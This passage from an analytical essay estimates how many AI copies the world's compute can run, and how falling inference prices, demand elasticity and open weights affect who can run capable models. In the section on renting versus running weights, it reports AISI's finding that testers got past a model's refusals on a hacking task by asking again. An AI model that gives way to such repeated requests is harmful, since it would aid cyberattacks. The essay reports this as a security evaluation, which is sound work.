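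The researchers support their estimate with a study by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, which found a 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency from 2023 to 2025 after controlling for hardware. But if that gain took two years, it amounts to only about 1.8-fold a year.

Du splits the fall in prices differently, attributing about −0.9% of it to cheaper hardware and 103.7% to a residual, the part measured inputs can't explain. Du interprets the residual as innovation in software and model design, but it could also include lower margins, especially since Du argues elsewhere that competition sped up the fall after May 2024. The result is therefore weak evidence that hardware contributed nothing.

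### Are open-weight prices a fair proxy for cost?

The case for using open-weight prices is strongest when many companies sell the same model and customers can easily switch between them. Using the lowest price also excludes sellers that charge extra for their reputation or for speed. Sellers can make a profit without invalidating the method. If the cheapest seller always has a 20% margin, its price falls at the same rate as its cost.

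The method gives the wrong rate when margins change. Only a few companies may offer a new type of model at first, and their margins may shrink as others enter. The calculation would then count some of the price decline from competition as algorithmic progress. A growing subsidy would have the same effect. A chip shortage could have the opposite effect, because higher rents would hide technical improvements.

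Providers of open-weight models may also have different costs from OpenAI or Anthropic. A large developer can fill bigger batches and design its models and serving software together. If its costs fall faster than other providers' costs, the calculation counts the difference as competition, even though it is technical progress.

In their earlier analysis, Gundlach and colleagues compared models from different dates at mid-2025 prices. Providers could run all of the models on current chips by then, so the comparison needed no hardware adjustment. The price of the cheapest open-weight models at a given score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell 7- to 28-fold a year, averaging about 12-fold. Regressions that included more of the open-weight models gave declines of only about 3- to 4-fold a year. This suggests that the choice of models affects the result more than the hardware adjustment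 does.

Open-weight prices are therefore a reasonable guide to whether technical progress has been fast, but a poor basis for estimating precisely how much each factor contributed to falling prices. Threefold a year is a plausible central estimate for algorithmic progress, though twofold or fivefold would also fit the evidence.

The causes of falling prices have different effects on how many AI systems can run. Better algorithms let existing chips do more work, while better hardware adds capacity only as companies buy and install new chips. Thinner margins lower prices without adding capacity. On the paper's estimates for the AIME, a provider that kept the same chips for a year could solve about 3.3 times as many problems at a given level of performance, even though the price of solving them fell 11.7-fold.

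## How many copies the available computing power can run

Two ways of counting the AI workers OpenAI could run in autumn 2025 give about 100,000 and about 80 million. Both divide the output of the same chips by what one worker needs. The results differ because one method measures that need in arithmetic operations, by comparison with the human brain, and the other measures it in tokens. A third approach estimates how many copies of a model could run on the chips that trained it.

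### Dividing by the brain's computing power

The brain method assumes that an AI worker needs about as much computation as a human brain, for which a common estimate is 10^15 operations a second. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's inference chips did about 10^25 operations a day. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so:

**copies = 10^25 / (10^15 × 86,400) ≈ 116,000**

Epoch AI rounds this to 100,000. Since the copies run around the clock, they amount to about 350,000 human-equivalent workers on eight-hour days.

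The brain's computing power is very uncertain, but the larger problem is that current models don't work like brains. Epoch AI puts the speed of human thought at 380 words a minute, or about 8.4 tokens a second. GPT-5 uses an estimated 100 to 600 billion operations per token, so writing at that speed takes 0.8 to 5 trillion operations a second. This is 200 to 1,200 times less than the estimate for the brain. Dividing the available computing power by the brain's therefore probably gives too low a count for tasks that current models can already do. That method may be more useful for a future AI that can do everything a person can, although nobody knows whether such a system would need more or less computation than a brain.

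### Running copies on the training chips

A developer that has just finished training a model has enough chips to run a great many copies of it.

Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, applied this reasoning to a hypothetical AI that could do any intellectual work a person can do remotely from a computer. He adapted his figures from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computing power such a system would need. He assumed that training would take 10^30 operations and that each copy would need 10^14 operations a second:

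**10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds ≈ 317 million years**

The computing power used to train a model could run several hundred million copies of it for a year each. Karnofsky compares this to 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The number of copies running at once depends on how long the training took. If it took a year, the same chips could run about 317 million copies at a time. If it took four months on three times as many chips, those chips could run about 950 million.

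The figure of 10^14 is a tenth of the report's central estimate. With the central estimate and the same training run, the result would fall to 32 million copies. Karnofsky argues that the report's central assumptions would give a higher number, because the training run would be larger too. His figures are for an AI that arrives around 2036 and are far beyond current practice. At the rate OpenAI's inference chips worked in the autumn of 2025, they would take about 270 years to perform 10^30 operations.

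Finnveden (2023), in *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs*, derived the number of copies from how developers train language models. Running a model with *p* parameters takes *k* × *p* operations per token, where *k* is a constant. The developer trains it on *m* tokens per parameter, or *m* × *p* tokens in total. Each training token costs about three times as much as a token in ordinary use, because the chips also have to work out how to adjust the weights. The total is:

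**training operations = 3 × *k* × *m* × *p*²**

If training lasts *N* seconds, the chips do 3*kmp*²/*N* operations a second. Dividing by the *kp* operations needed for each token gives the number of tokens the same chips can produce once training is over:

**tokens per second = 3 × *m* × *p* / *N***

The number of copies that a model's training chips can run grows with the size of the model. A model with ten times as many parameters takes 100 times as much computation to train but only ten times as much to run. If training takes the same amount of time, the chips used to train the larger model can run ten times as many copies of it.

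For a rough lower bound, Finnveden assumed that the world would use a quarter of its AI chips to train one model for a year. In 2023, a quarter of the chips could perform about 10^21 operations a second. With 20 training tokens per parameter and chips that are busy half the time, the model would have 11 trillion parameters. The same chips could then produce 23 million tokens a second, enough for about 500,000 copies writing 50 tokens a second each. (The last line of the calculation has 16 trillion parameters, apparently by mistake, since only 11 trillion gives the stated result.)

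Training small models for longer would raise the number of copies, and so would reinforcement learning. For a fixed amount of training compute, the number of tokens generated per second grows with the square root of *m*, the ratio of training tokens to parameters, so Llama 3 8B's ratio of about 1,900 would give nearly ten times as many tokens as a ratio of 20. Reinforcement learning increases the compute needed for training relative to running the model, because the model may write thousands of tokens for each reward. Finnveden accounts for this with a factor *H*, the number of tokens behind each training example, which multiplies both the training compute and the number of copies.

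Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a similar estimate in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He expects that the resources used to train a powerful AI could run millions of copies of it, which he says matches the cluster sizes projected for about 2027. He expects these copies to work at 10 to 100 times human speed. One million copies running day and night at ten times human speed would do as much work as 30 million people working eight-hour days.

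The training method counts only the chips used for the final training run, so it could greatly underestimate how many copies a developer can run. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between inference and research in 2025. In 2024, most of the research share went to experiments rather than final training runs. However, a developer that wants to train a successor can't use all of its training chips to run copies.

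### Counting tokens

The token method starts from the number of tokens AI systems produce. Epoch AI used it in October 2025 to estimate how many human-equivalent workers OpenAI could run on tasks its models can do. The calculation uses the number of tokens OpenAI produces in a day and the number that equals one person's working day.

In one of its two estimates of OpenAI's output, Epoch AI assumed, based on press reports, that OpenAI had computing power equal to 1.1 million H100s and used 44% of it, or about 480,000 H100s, for inference. It also assumed that these chips do useful arithmetic 5% to 30% of the time. This gives the 10^25 operations a day used above, enough for roughly 10 to 100 trillion GPT-5 tokens.

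The other estimate uses the number of messages. ChatGPT probably sent about 4 billion a day by September 2025. At 4,000 tokens each, including reasoning, that makes 16 trillion tokens a day. Adding a quarter for customers who use the models through their own software brings the total to 20 trillion. Epoch AI combined the two estimates and got a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. Google's models reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, or about 32 trillion a day. This may include text that users sent, so it is only a rough check.

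To convert tokens into working days, Epoch AI first used the speed of human thought. At 380 words a minute, a person gets through about 240,000 tokens in eight hours:

**19 trillion / 240,000 ≈ 80 million workers**

This treats a GPT-5 token as equal to a token of human thought, which is doubtful. A model may write many tokens to work out something that a person sees at once, but GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a person would use thinking about it.

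Epoch AI's other ratio comes from tests by METR, a research organisation that times skilled people on software tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI systems. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. An eight-hour day of such work would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, so:

**19 trillion / 8 million ≈ 2.4 million workers**

**19 trillion / 800,000 ≈ 24 million workers**

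Before ChatGPT existed, the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak estimated 100,000 to 1 million tokens an hour in *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (Barak, 2022), the same range as for GPT-5 on METR's tasks. He started from ordinary speech, at about 10,000 tokens an hour, then allowed for unspoken thought and for writing many answers and choosing the best. He called his numbers very rough, so the match is partly luck.

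Epoch AI's combined estimate has a median of 7 million workers and a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The median corresponds to about 2.7 million tokens per working day, well within the range from METR's tasks. Those tasks are the better basis for software work because they show how many tokens the model needed to do the job, but it is less clear how well they represent other work.

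Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million is 70 times the brain method's 100,000, not around 500 times, as Epoch AI says. If both methods count eight-hour days, the ratio falls to about 20.

OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens a day come to about 220 million a second. If each copy writes 50 tokens a second, an average of about 4.4 million copies are running at once, each doing the work of 1.6 people. If each copy writes twice as fast, half as many are running and they do the same total amount of work.

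### The same calculation with newer figures

In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI was using computing power equal to 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. If half of it went to inference, that share equals about 870,000 H100s, or 1.8 times the earlier figure. A few months of growth at OpenAI's 2025 rate would produce most of the increase.

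The table scales up the calculation, assuming the same number of tokens per chip. The last column covers all the AI chips in the world. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put their combined computing power as equivalent to more than 15 million H100s in January 2026.

| Quantity | OpenAI, autumn 2025 | OpenAI, end of 2025 | All AI chips, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power for inference, in H100s | 480,000 | 870,000 | 15 million |
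| Tokens per day | 19 trillion | 34 trillion | 590 trillion |
| Workers, from the speed of thought | 80 million | 140 million | 2.5 billion |
| Workers, from METR's tasks | 2.4 to 24 million | 4.3 to 43 million | 74 to 740 million |
| Workers, combined median | 7 million | 13 million | 220 million |
| Copies, from the brain method | 116,000 | 210,000 | 3.6 million |

The last column is a hypothetical maximum for that date, assuming that nobody trains models or runs experiments and that every chip serves a model as efficiently as OpenAI's chips do. Many older chips have too little memory to do so. Even 220 million workers would be only about 4% of the world's working-age population.

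OpenAI could run only a small part of that total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used around 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta together probably used less than half.

### Which price cuts add capacity

Whether a fall in price lets the world run more AI workers depends on its cause. Starting from 1,000 human-equivalent workers at a fixed capability, the yearly factors from *The Price of Progress* for GPQA Diamond (3.2 for algorithms, 1.43 for hardware and 1.15 for competition) give:

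| What stays the same | What adds workers | Workers after one year |
|---|---|---|
| The chips | Algorithms | 3,200 |
| Total spending on chips | Algorithms and hardware | 4,600 |
| One buyer's budget | Algorithms, hardware and lower margins | 5,300 |

Hardware counts from the second row on, where the same yearly spending buys more computing power.

Lower margins count only in the third row. One customer can use the saving to run more copies, but if all customers do so, the provider has to buy more chips, turn some orders away or raise the price again. If the provider has idle chips, however, a price cut can bring them into use.

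The number of workers in the first row could be anywhere from 1,500 to 6,800, because the estimate for algorithms has a wide interval. Part of the gain from algorithms may also come from shorter reasoning, which adds workers but not copies.

### Growth of the chip stock

The number of chips has also been growing fast. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* estimates that total computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. More recent growth has been slower, at 2.6-fold in a year according to a November 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

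Sales data suggest that growth in the total stock slowed because sales began growing more slowly. The computing power added each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If sales keep growing at a constant rate, the total stock eventually grows at about the same rate. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which predicted growth of 2.25-fold a year through 2027, attributed 1.35-fold to more efficient chips and 1.65-fold to higher production.

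Multiplying the growth in computing power by the gain from algorithms gives the yearly growth in the number of workers the world could run at a fixed capability:

**2.6 × 3.2 ≈ 8.3-fold a year**

The 2.6-fold growth in computing power already includes better chips, so the calculation omits the hardware factor of 1.43. Calculating from spending gives the same result. If computing power grew 2.6-fold and performance per dollar grew 1.43-fold, spending grew about 1.8-fold, and 1.8 × 4.6 is again about 8.3.

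The November estimate also includes 4.6-fold growth in capacity for agentic inference, which happens to equal the gain at fixed spending. Multiplying this by the 3.2-fold gain from algorithms would give almost 15-fold growth, but would probably count some progress twice. If new chips are that much better at inference, hardware explains more of the past fall in prices and algorithms explain less. With spending up 1.8-fold, inference capacity per dollar would have grown 2.5-fold, leaving algorithms to account for 1.8-fold of the gain at fixed spending. Multiplying 1.8 by 4.6 again gives total growth of 8.3-fold.

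All of these calculations combine data from different periods, because the price data end in November 2025. They also assume that algorithms improved at the same rate for GPQA Diamond as for other work.

If the number of AI workers OpenAI can run grows 8.3-fold a year, the 13 million at the end of 2025 would become roughly 105 million at the end of 2026, all at about GPT-5's level. OpenAI's fleet has grown faster than the world's. Epoch AI estimates that it grew about 17-fold in two years, and OpenAI has committed to spending around $50 billion on computing power in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. But the starting point is much more uncertain than the growth rate. For the autumn of 2025 alone, the upper end of the interval is 750 times the lower end.

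### Tasks, speed, long contexts and larger models

Extra human-equivalent AI workers may be of little use in a job that includes tasks AI can't do. Suppose AI can do 80% of the work in a job and a person has to do the rest. A person who does only that 20% can cover five jobs, and the other 80% of those jobs is enough work for four AI workers. A fifth AI worker would add nothing unless the employer hired another person.

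Errors in long tasks can also limit how many workers a user can run. Barak points out that a model with a 5% chance of error at each step may go wrong in an exchange of more than 20 steps. If the errors are independent and the model can't correct them, it completes 20 steps without a mistake only 36% of the time. If every attempt ran to the end and the user had to restart after each failure, each success would take almost three times as many tokens, and the user could run only about a third as many workers.

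The count also doesn't measure how fast the work gets done. At the median ratio of 2.7 million tokens per working day, a copy that writes 50 tokens a second needs 15 hours to do what a person does in eight. The copy would be faster if many of those tokens were input, because a model can read a long text in parallel. More copies help if the work splits into independent parts, but they can't speed up steps that each depend on the one before. Finnveden doubts that most tasks split well enough to use 23 million parallel streams efficiently, although one copy could split into ten copies, explore ten ideas and then read all the results at once.

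Extra computing power can also go into longer reasoning by fewer copies, so a large supply of tokens doesn't have to mean a large number of separate agents. A reviewer of Finnveden's post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, objected that reasoning models such as o1 use extra computing power to give better answers, so the result may not look like a crowd of mediocre workers. Finnveden replied that a system which needs far more explicit thought than a skilled person still fits that description.

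Long contexts also reduce the number of copies, as in the earlier example of a server with room for 68 short conversations but only two long ones. This limit comes from memory, so a count based on arithmetic can miss it. Epoch AI says long contexts would appear in its calculation as a lower share of useful arithmetic, and that counting memory bandwidth directly would be more accurate. In *Is a compute crunch coming*, Epoch AI says a shortage is likely near if current trends continue, particularly for the long contexts that agents use. A later estimate, listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, starts from memory instead of arithmetic.

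Finally, companies switch to new models. In the October 2025 calculation, a million output tokens from GPT-5 cost $10, a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's launch price. If the price difference reflects a difference in computing power, moving all of OpenAI's inference from GPT-5 to Astra would cut the number of tokens to a fifth, which would outweigh the gain from a year of better algorithms. The number of workers would fall less if Astra needed fewer tokens for the same task, and Astra could also do tasks that GPT-5 could not.

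The chips that exist today can run fewer copies of a larger model. Finnveden's formula seems to imply that larger models come with more copies because it assumes that the developer has already acquired enough chips to train the larger model.

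## Whether cheaper inference leads to more copies

The world's chips can run many more AI copies than people need. Cheaper inference leads to more copies only if buyers order more AI work and the extra work goes to additional copies.

### How demand responds to price

Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand. If a 1% price cut raises use by 0.5%, the elasticity is 0.5. For larger price changes, assuming a constant elasticity:

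**new use / old use = (old price / new price)^elasticity**

Suppose a group of customers spends $1,000 a day on 100 million tokens, at $10 per million. The price then falls to $1 per million.

| Elasticity | Tokens per day | Spending per day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 316 million | $316 |
| 1 | 1 billion | $1,000 |
| 2 | 10 billion | $10,000 |

Use rises in every row, but spending rises only if the elasticity is above 1. Keeping the buyer's budget fixed while prices fall means assuming an elasticity of exactly 1.

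The same threshold applies to chips. If the price fell because each token now takes a tenth of the computing power, customers in the first row need only about a third as much computing power as before, while those in the last row need ten times as much. Economists call extra use that offsets an efficiency gain a rebound effect, and they call it the Jevons paradox when it more than cancels the gain. William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal.

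The number of copies can grow without a Jevons paradox. At an elasticity of 0.5, customers could run about three times as many copies on a third of the chips, if each copy uses as many tokens as before.

### Four ways to use a price cut

That condition often fails. Suppose a buyer runs 1,000 copies, each of which uses 200,000 tokens an hour at $5 per million. The price of the model then falls tenfold, to $0.50. The buyer could respond in four ways:

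| Response | Copies | Tokens per copy per hour | Price per million tokens | Spending per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run more copies | 10,000 | 200,000 | $0.50 | $1,000 |
| Reason longer on each task | 1,000 | 2 million | $0.50 | $1,000 |
| Move to a better model | 1,000 | 200,000 | $5 | $1,000 |
| Spend less | 1,000 | 200,000 | $0.50 | $100 |

In the table, only running more copies enlarges the population, but the row for longer reasoning assumes that the extra tokens fit into the same hour, for example because each copy explores several solutions in parallel. If copies can't work any faster, longer reasoning also enlarges the population, because each task takes ten times as long and the buyer needs ten times as many copies at once to complete the same number of tasks.

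Most buyers probably mix these responses. For buyers who stay with the same model, total tokens equal copies multiplied by tokens per copy, so the elasticities add up:

**elasticity of tokens = elasticity of copies + elasticity of tokens per copy**

If a tenfold price cut raises token use tenfold, the elasticity of token use is 1. But if each copy also uses four times as many tokens as before, the number of copies grows only 2.5-fold, an elasticity of 0.4.

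Agents widen this gap between tokens and copies. Epoch AI cites OpenRouter data in which the average request has about 6,000 input tokens, while agentic coding requests average around 25,000. A customer who replaces a chatbot with a coding agent may use several times as many tokens without running more copies.

Du found no clear trend in flagship prices, so buyers who always choose the best model save little money that they could spend on running more copies.

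### Whether efficiency raises spending on compute

After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, many commentators predicted that more efficient models would reduce demand for AI chips. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, replied by invoking the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases total consumption of it. Epoch AI agreed with his conclusion but not with his analogy. Most studies of modern energy markets find that the rebound, meaning the extra use that efficiency encourages, is too small to raise total energy use, and the size of the rebound in one market is a poor guide to its size in another. For example, more efficient use of water has often increased total consumption, while better fuel economy in cars has mostly saved money.

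Epoch AI argues that the outcome depends on whether AI is a gross substitute for other goods. If it is, a fall in the price of AI makes buyers replace so much else with AI, including human labour, that AI's share of total spending rises. If AI is a gross complement, its share falls. In a standard model with elasticity of substitution σ:

**AI spending / other spending = constant × (AI price / other prices)^(1 − σ)**

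AI is a gross substitute if σ is above 1. A tenfold fall in the relative price of AI raises the spending ratio tenfold if σ = 2, but reduces it to about a third of its original value if σ = 0.5. In this model, σ is almost the same as the price elasticity of demand while AI is a small part of the economy.

The history of computing shows that σ can change. The inflation-adjusted cost of computation fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. The share of the American economy spent on computers rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% in 2000, then fell after the dot-com crash. Epoch AI suggests that the market had become saturated. A second mobile phone, for instance, adds little for someone who can use only one at a time.

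Epoch AI expects efficiency gains to increase spending if AI can automate a wide range of work. Labour receives about 60% of American GDP, while spending on all computing hardware was about 0.6% when Epoch AI made the argument. If AI could replace workers in every task, spending on compute could rise 100-fold as a share of the economy. If AI stalled at the level of the chatbots of early 2025, nearly everyone who wanted one would eventually have one, and further efficiency gains would reduce spending.

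Spending on AI compute grew more than a thousandfold while algorithms became more efficient, and it has kept growing. According to Epoch AI, investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7% before the boom. It also estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

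These figures refute the claim that efficiency always reduces spending, but they don't show that efficiency caused the growth. Investors may have spent more because they expected better models, whatever the price of running the old ones. Much of the money also went into training. Epoch AI gives two reasons why efficiency might raise spending. One is that people can afford more AI services and use them in place of other inputs. The other is that better algorithms make large training runs more worthwhile, which does not by itself add copies.

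There is some direct evidence that AI replaces labour. In a survey of 1,106 employed American adults by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos, one in five said AI now did work they had once given to a coworker or contractor. But the survey doesn't show how much work shifted to AI, or whether lower prices contributed.

### What token volumes show

Token volumes are a better proxy for the number of copies than spending is, because they don't include training budgets. They also measure actual use, since, as Du points out, buyers can't store or resell tokens.

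Google's models reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens in July 2025. By May 2026, according to Epoch AI, Google claimed to be serving 1.2 billion tokens a second, or about 3,200 trillion in a 31-day month. The newsletter Exponential View put the total for all providers at 40,000 trillion a quarter, about four times Google's volume.

Epoch AI says both totals have been growing around tenfold a year. Google's growth since July 2025 looks slower, at 3.3-fold in ten months, or about fourfold a year. Either growth slowed or the two figures cover different products.

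An elasticity calculated by comparing this growth with the fall in prices depends almost entirely on which price is used. If tokens grow tenfold a year and prices fall 40% a year, as in Zhu's index, the apparent elasticity is about 4.5. With Emberson and Roodman's 13-fold annual fall in the cost of a task, it is about 0.9. Neither number is a real elasticity, because use would have grown even at constant prices as models improved and companies built AI into more products. Many people who read an AI summary above their search results never asked or paid for it. Google decides how many of these summaries to produce, so their number depends on how Google responds to costs.

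Price cuts for a single model are more informative, since analysts can compare the change in its use with the change for models whose prices stayed the same. But the result can greatly overstate the growth in total AI use. O'Reilly's *This Week in AI* reports that xAI priced Grok 4.6 low enough for teams to move work to it. If those teams had been using other models, the number of Grok copies rose while the total barely changed.

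Token volumes also allow a rough estimate of the number of copies. Exponential View's total comes to about 5 billion tokens a second, most of them input. Epoch AI assumes eight input tokens per output token for general use. At that ratio, all providers together produce about 570 million output tokens a second, equivalent to 11 million copies each writing 50 tokens a second. At the 25-to-1 ratio Epoch AI uses for coding agents, the estimate drops to about 4 million copies, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier estimate of 4.4 million at OpenAI alone.

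Even if 11 million copies were running, a large share would not be pursuing long tasks but writing a search summary or a chat reply that takes a few seconds. However, the estimate leaves out agents that are waiting for a program to finish or a person to respond.

### Demand that providers can't serve

Use can't grow faster than providers can supply it. Epoch AI estimated how many output tokens a second Nvidia's Blackwell chips could have produced in late 2025 with a model like Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model from China. Its estimates range from 500 million for requests with 128,000 input tokens to 20 billion for requests with 8,000. This capacity grows about 3.4-fold a year for a model of constant size, well below the tenfold growth that Epoch AI reports for token use.

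Epoch AI used two companies that use AI heavily to estimate how many tokens programmers alone might want. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or about 1 million output tokens per employee per day. Apple reportedly lets some of its engineers spend up to $300 a day, enough for about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6. There are about 30 million software engineers worldwide, and 47% of developers in a 2025 survey used AI daily. If 47% of all software engineers used as many tokens as Meta's employees or as Apple's limit allows, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second.

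The top of that range is probably too high as a forecast, because it assumes that Apple spends up to its limit and that every engineer uses the cheaper model. But it shows how far demand could grow without any new kind of customer. At the longest context length, the top of the range is eight times what the Blackwell chips could supply.

Epoch AI expects a shortage of computing capacity to raise the price of tokens from large models, while everyday users move to smaller, cheaper ones. Anthropic had already reduced its usage quotas at peak hours. In a shortage, the number of copies depends mainly on capacity, and demand determines the price. Serving a model more efficiently then adds copies even if the provider doesn't lower its price, because customers are already waiting to use them.

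### Work for hundreds of millions of agents

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming. Is there work for them?*, an October 2026 Epoch AI article by Jason Li and Lynette Bye, says that the chips companies are installing could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. In an Epoch AI report from the same day, Li estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open models. He bases this on the supply of high-bandwidth memory, benchmarks of how well chips serve models, and the cost of running an agent for an hour.

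The United States has roughly 160 million employed people, so agents on frontier models would outnumber them only at the very top of Li's range. The choice of model matters more than the uncertainty within that range. The number of agents stays in the tens or low hundreds of millions if buyers use the chips for frontier models, but could be more than ten times as large if they choose efficient open models.

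Running these 33 to 171 million agents all year would cost about $145 billion to $750 billion at $0.50 an hour, the token cost of Anthropic's example coding session with Claude Opus 5.5. That is about 1% to 4% of what American workers earn in a year, assuming labour receives 60% of a GDP of about $30 trillion. Agents that work without pause would probably cost more. The sum is large but plausible if the agents can do work that employers now pay people for.

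Adding copies of an AI model doesn't help if the model can't do the work, however cheap the copies are, and so far models often can't. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

The work also has to be divisible. In a report on automated research, Phil Trammell of Epoch AI argues that even millions of virtual researchers might make limited progress if nobody can divide their work, coordinate it and combine the results. The same problem could limit demand for agents in ordinary companies, where a manager who can direct ten agents may have no use for a thousand.

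Demand could still grow well beyond the work that people do today, because at a low enough price even tasks of little value would be worth delegating. A household could have an agent check every bill for errors, and a company could have one read every contract it has ever signed. Few people would pay a person to do this, but an agent could be worth using even if it did the job slightly worse, because it would save so much time and money. The number of such tasks is probably very large, but the price at which people would bother to delegate them is unknown.

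### How many agents are in use

Direct counts of agents are rare. In September 2026, Anthropic said roughly 30,000 agents ran at once on its main internal platform. About 1,100 organisations would have to run that many at once to reach the lower end of Li's range for frontier models.

Meta's token use gives a similar order of magnitude. Its 60 trillion tokens a month amount to about 900,000 output tokens a second at Epoch AI's 25-to-1 ratio of input to output tokens. At 50 output tokens a second each, that would take about 18,000 copies generating output continuously, or roughly one for every five employees. More copies would be running at busy times, and still more if agents spend much of their time waiting.

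Both companies develop AI and have unusually good access to it, so most employers probably run far fewer agents per employee. Neither figure shows the effect of price, because an AI developer can give its staff access to models at cost but also employs many programmers, whose work suits current agents especially well.

There is no public count of the AI copies running worldwide. Companies publish totals of tokens, messages or users, but these don't show how many copies run at the same time, how long each one runs, how many act as agents or how many operators run them. The totals also leave out open-weight models that people run on their own hardware, where no provider sees the tokens.

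## Who can afford to run capable models

A price cut adds operators as well as copies when it lets more people afford a useful agent. Suppose a market has one large firm that can spend $10,000 a day on agents, 100 businesses that can spend $100 each and 10,000 households that can spend $1 each. Every operator needs its agents to run all day.

| Price of an agent per day | Copies | Operators | Large firm's share of copies |
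|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 400 | 101 | 50% |
| $5 | 4,000 | 101 | 50% |
| $0.50 | 60,000 | 10,101 | 33% |

When the price drops from $50 to $5, existing operators run more copies, but there are no new operators because a household still can't afford an agent. The drop to $0.50 adds 10,000 operators. The large firm then runs 100 times as many copies as it did at the start, but they make up a smaller share of all copies.

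People can rent a model by the minute. Anthropic's example coding session costs $0.50 an hour, and at that rate $20 a month pays for 40 hours of Claude Opus 5.5. Many people in rich countries can therefore afford to use one copy of a strong model now and then. Money becomes an obstacle when they want to run many copies, or to run a model without going through a provider.

### Renting a model or running the weights

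An operator who rents a model sends every request to a provider, which can read it, refuse it or close the account. An operator who downloads an open-weight model can run it where no provider sees the requests. There are also arrangements in between:

| Arrangement | Who can see the requests | Who can cut the operator off |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model, rented from its developer | The developer | The developer |
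| Open-weight model, rented from a hosting company | The hosting company | The hosting company, though the operator can switch to another |
| Open-weight model on a rented server | Normally only the operator | The server's owner |
| Open-weight model on the operator's own hardware | Only the operator | No company |

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for dangerous abilities. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, monitoring, automatic filters and bans all require control over access, so a developer that releases a model's weights can never again impose them on every user. The developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests before release, but people with the weights can often undo that training easily. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past the refusals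 by asking again a few times.

Many operators have harmless reasons to run the weights themselves. Their data stays private, they can adapt the model to their work, and no provider can change or withdraw it.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how the same gain in efficiency can spread a capability and still leave the richest developers ahead. In their model, money buys computing power at a rate *f_h*, which depends on hardware, and computing power produces performance at a rate *f_a*, which depends on algorithms:

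**performance = f_a(f_h(investment))**

A given level of AI performance requires less investment each year, so more actors can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A given investment also buys more performance each year, for rich and poor actors alike, which they call the performance effect.

The paper is about the cost of training. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The argument also applies to inference if "investment" means money spent running a model, since larger models and longer reasoning usually give better results.

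In a hypothetical example, every tenfold increase in either spending or efficiency adds 10 points to a score:

| Actor | Daily spending | Score at first | After a 10-fold efficiency gain | After a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | $1 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Company | $100 | 40 | 50 | 70 |
| Large developer | $10,000 | 60 | 70 | 90 |

If a capability requires a score of 50, only the large developer has it at first. The company gets it after the first gain and the individual gets it later, but the large developer stays 40 points ahead of the individual throughout. The access effect should therefore make each existing capability less concentrated, while the performance effect should mean that the newest capabilities always appear first among the largest spenders.

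According to Pilz and colleagues, the gap narrows if performance reaches a ceiling. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a richer developer gains almost nothing from a better program. Even at a ceiling, a large developer can run more copies or faster ones. They add that in direct competition, such as financial trading or a lawsuit, a very small lead may be worth a great deal.

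The gap widens if the leaders keep increasing their spending. Training GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million in 2020, while GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. Leaders may also keep their best methods secret. OpenAI described GPT-2's design and training data in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about either for GPT-4.

The basic model in Pilz and colleagues' paper assumes that actors can use only the AI models they train themselves. The paper later drops this assumption, which is wrong for inference because most operators use a model that somebody else trained. These operators can get a new capability as soon as its developer sells access or releases the weights.

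### Testing the two effects against prices

The access effect fits the price data well. The cost of reaching a given score on GPQA Diamond fell about 5.3-fold a year in the MIT estimates, and Emberson and Roodman found a 13-fold fall across five benchmarks. AISI found the same pattern in hacking tasks. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, came out four months after Claude Opus 4.6. On tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus cost $15.17.

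If the cost of a capability falls *f*-fold a year, a buyer with a smaller budget per task has to wait:

**years of waiting = ln(spending ratio) / ln(*f*)**

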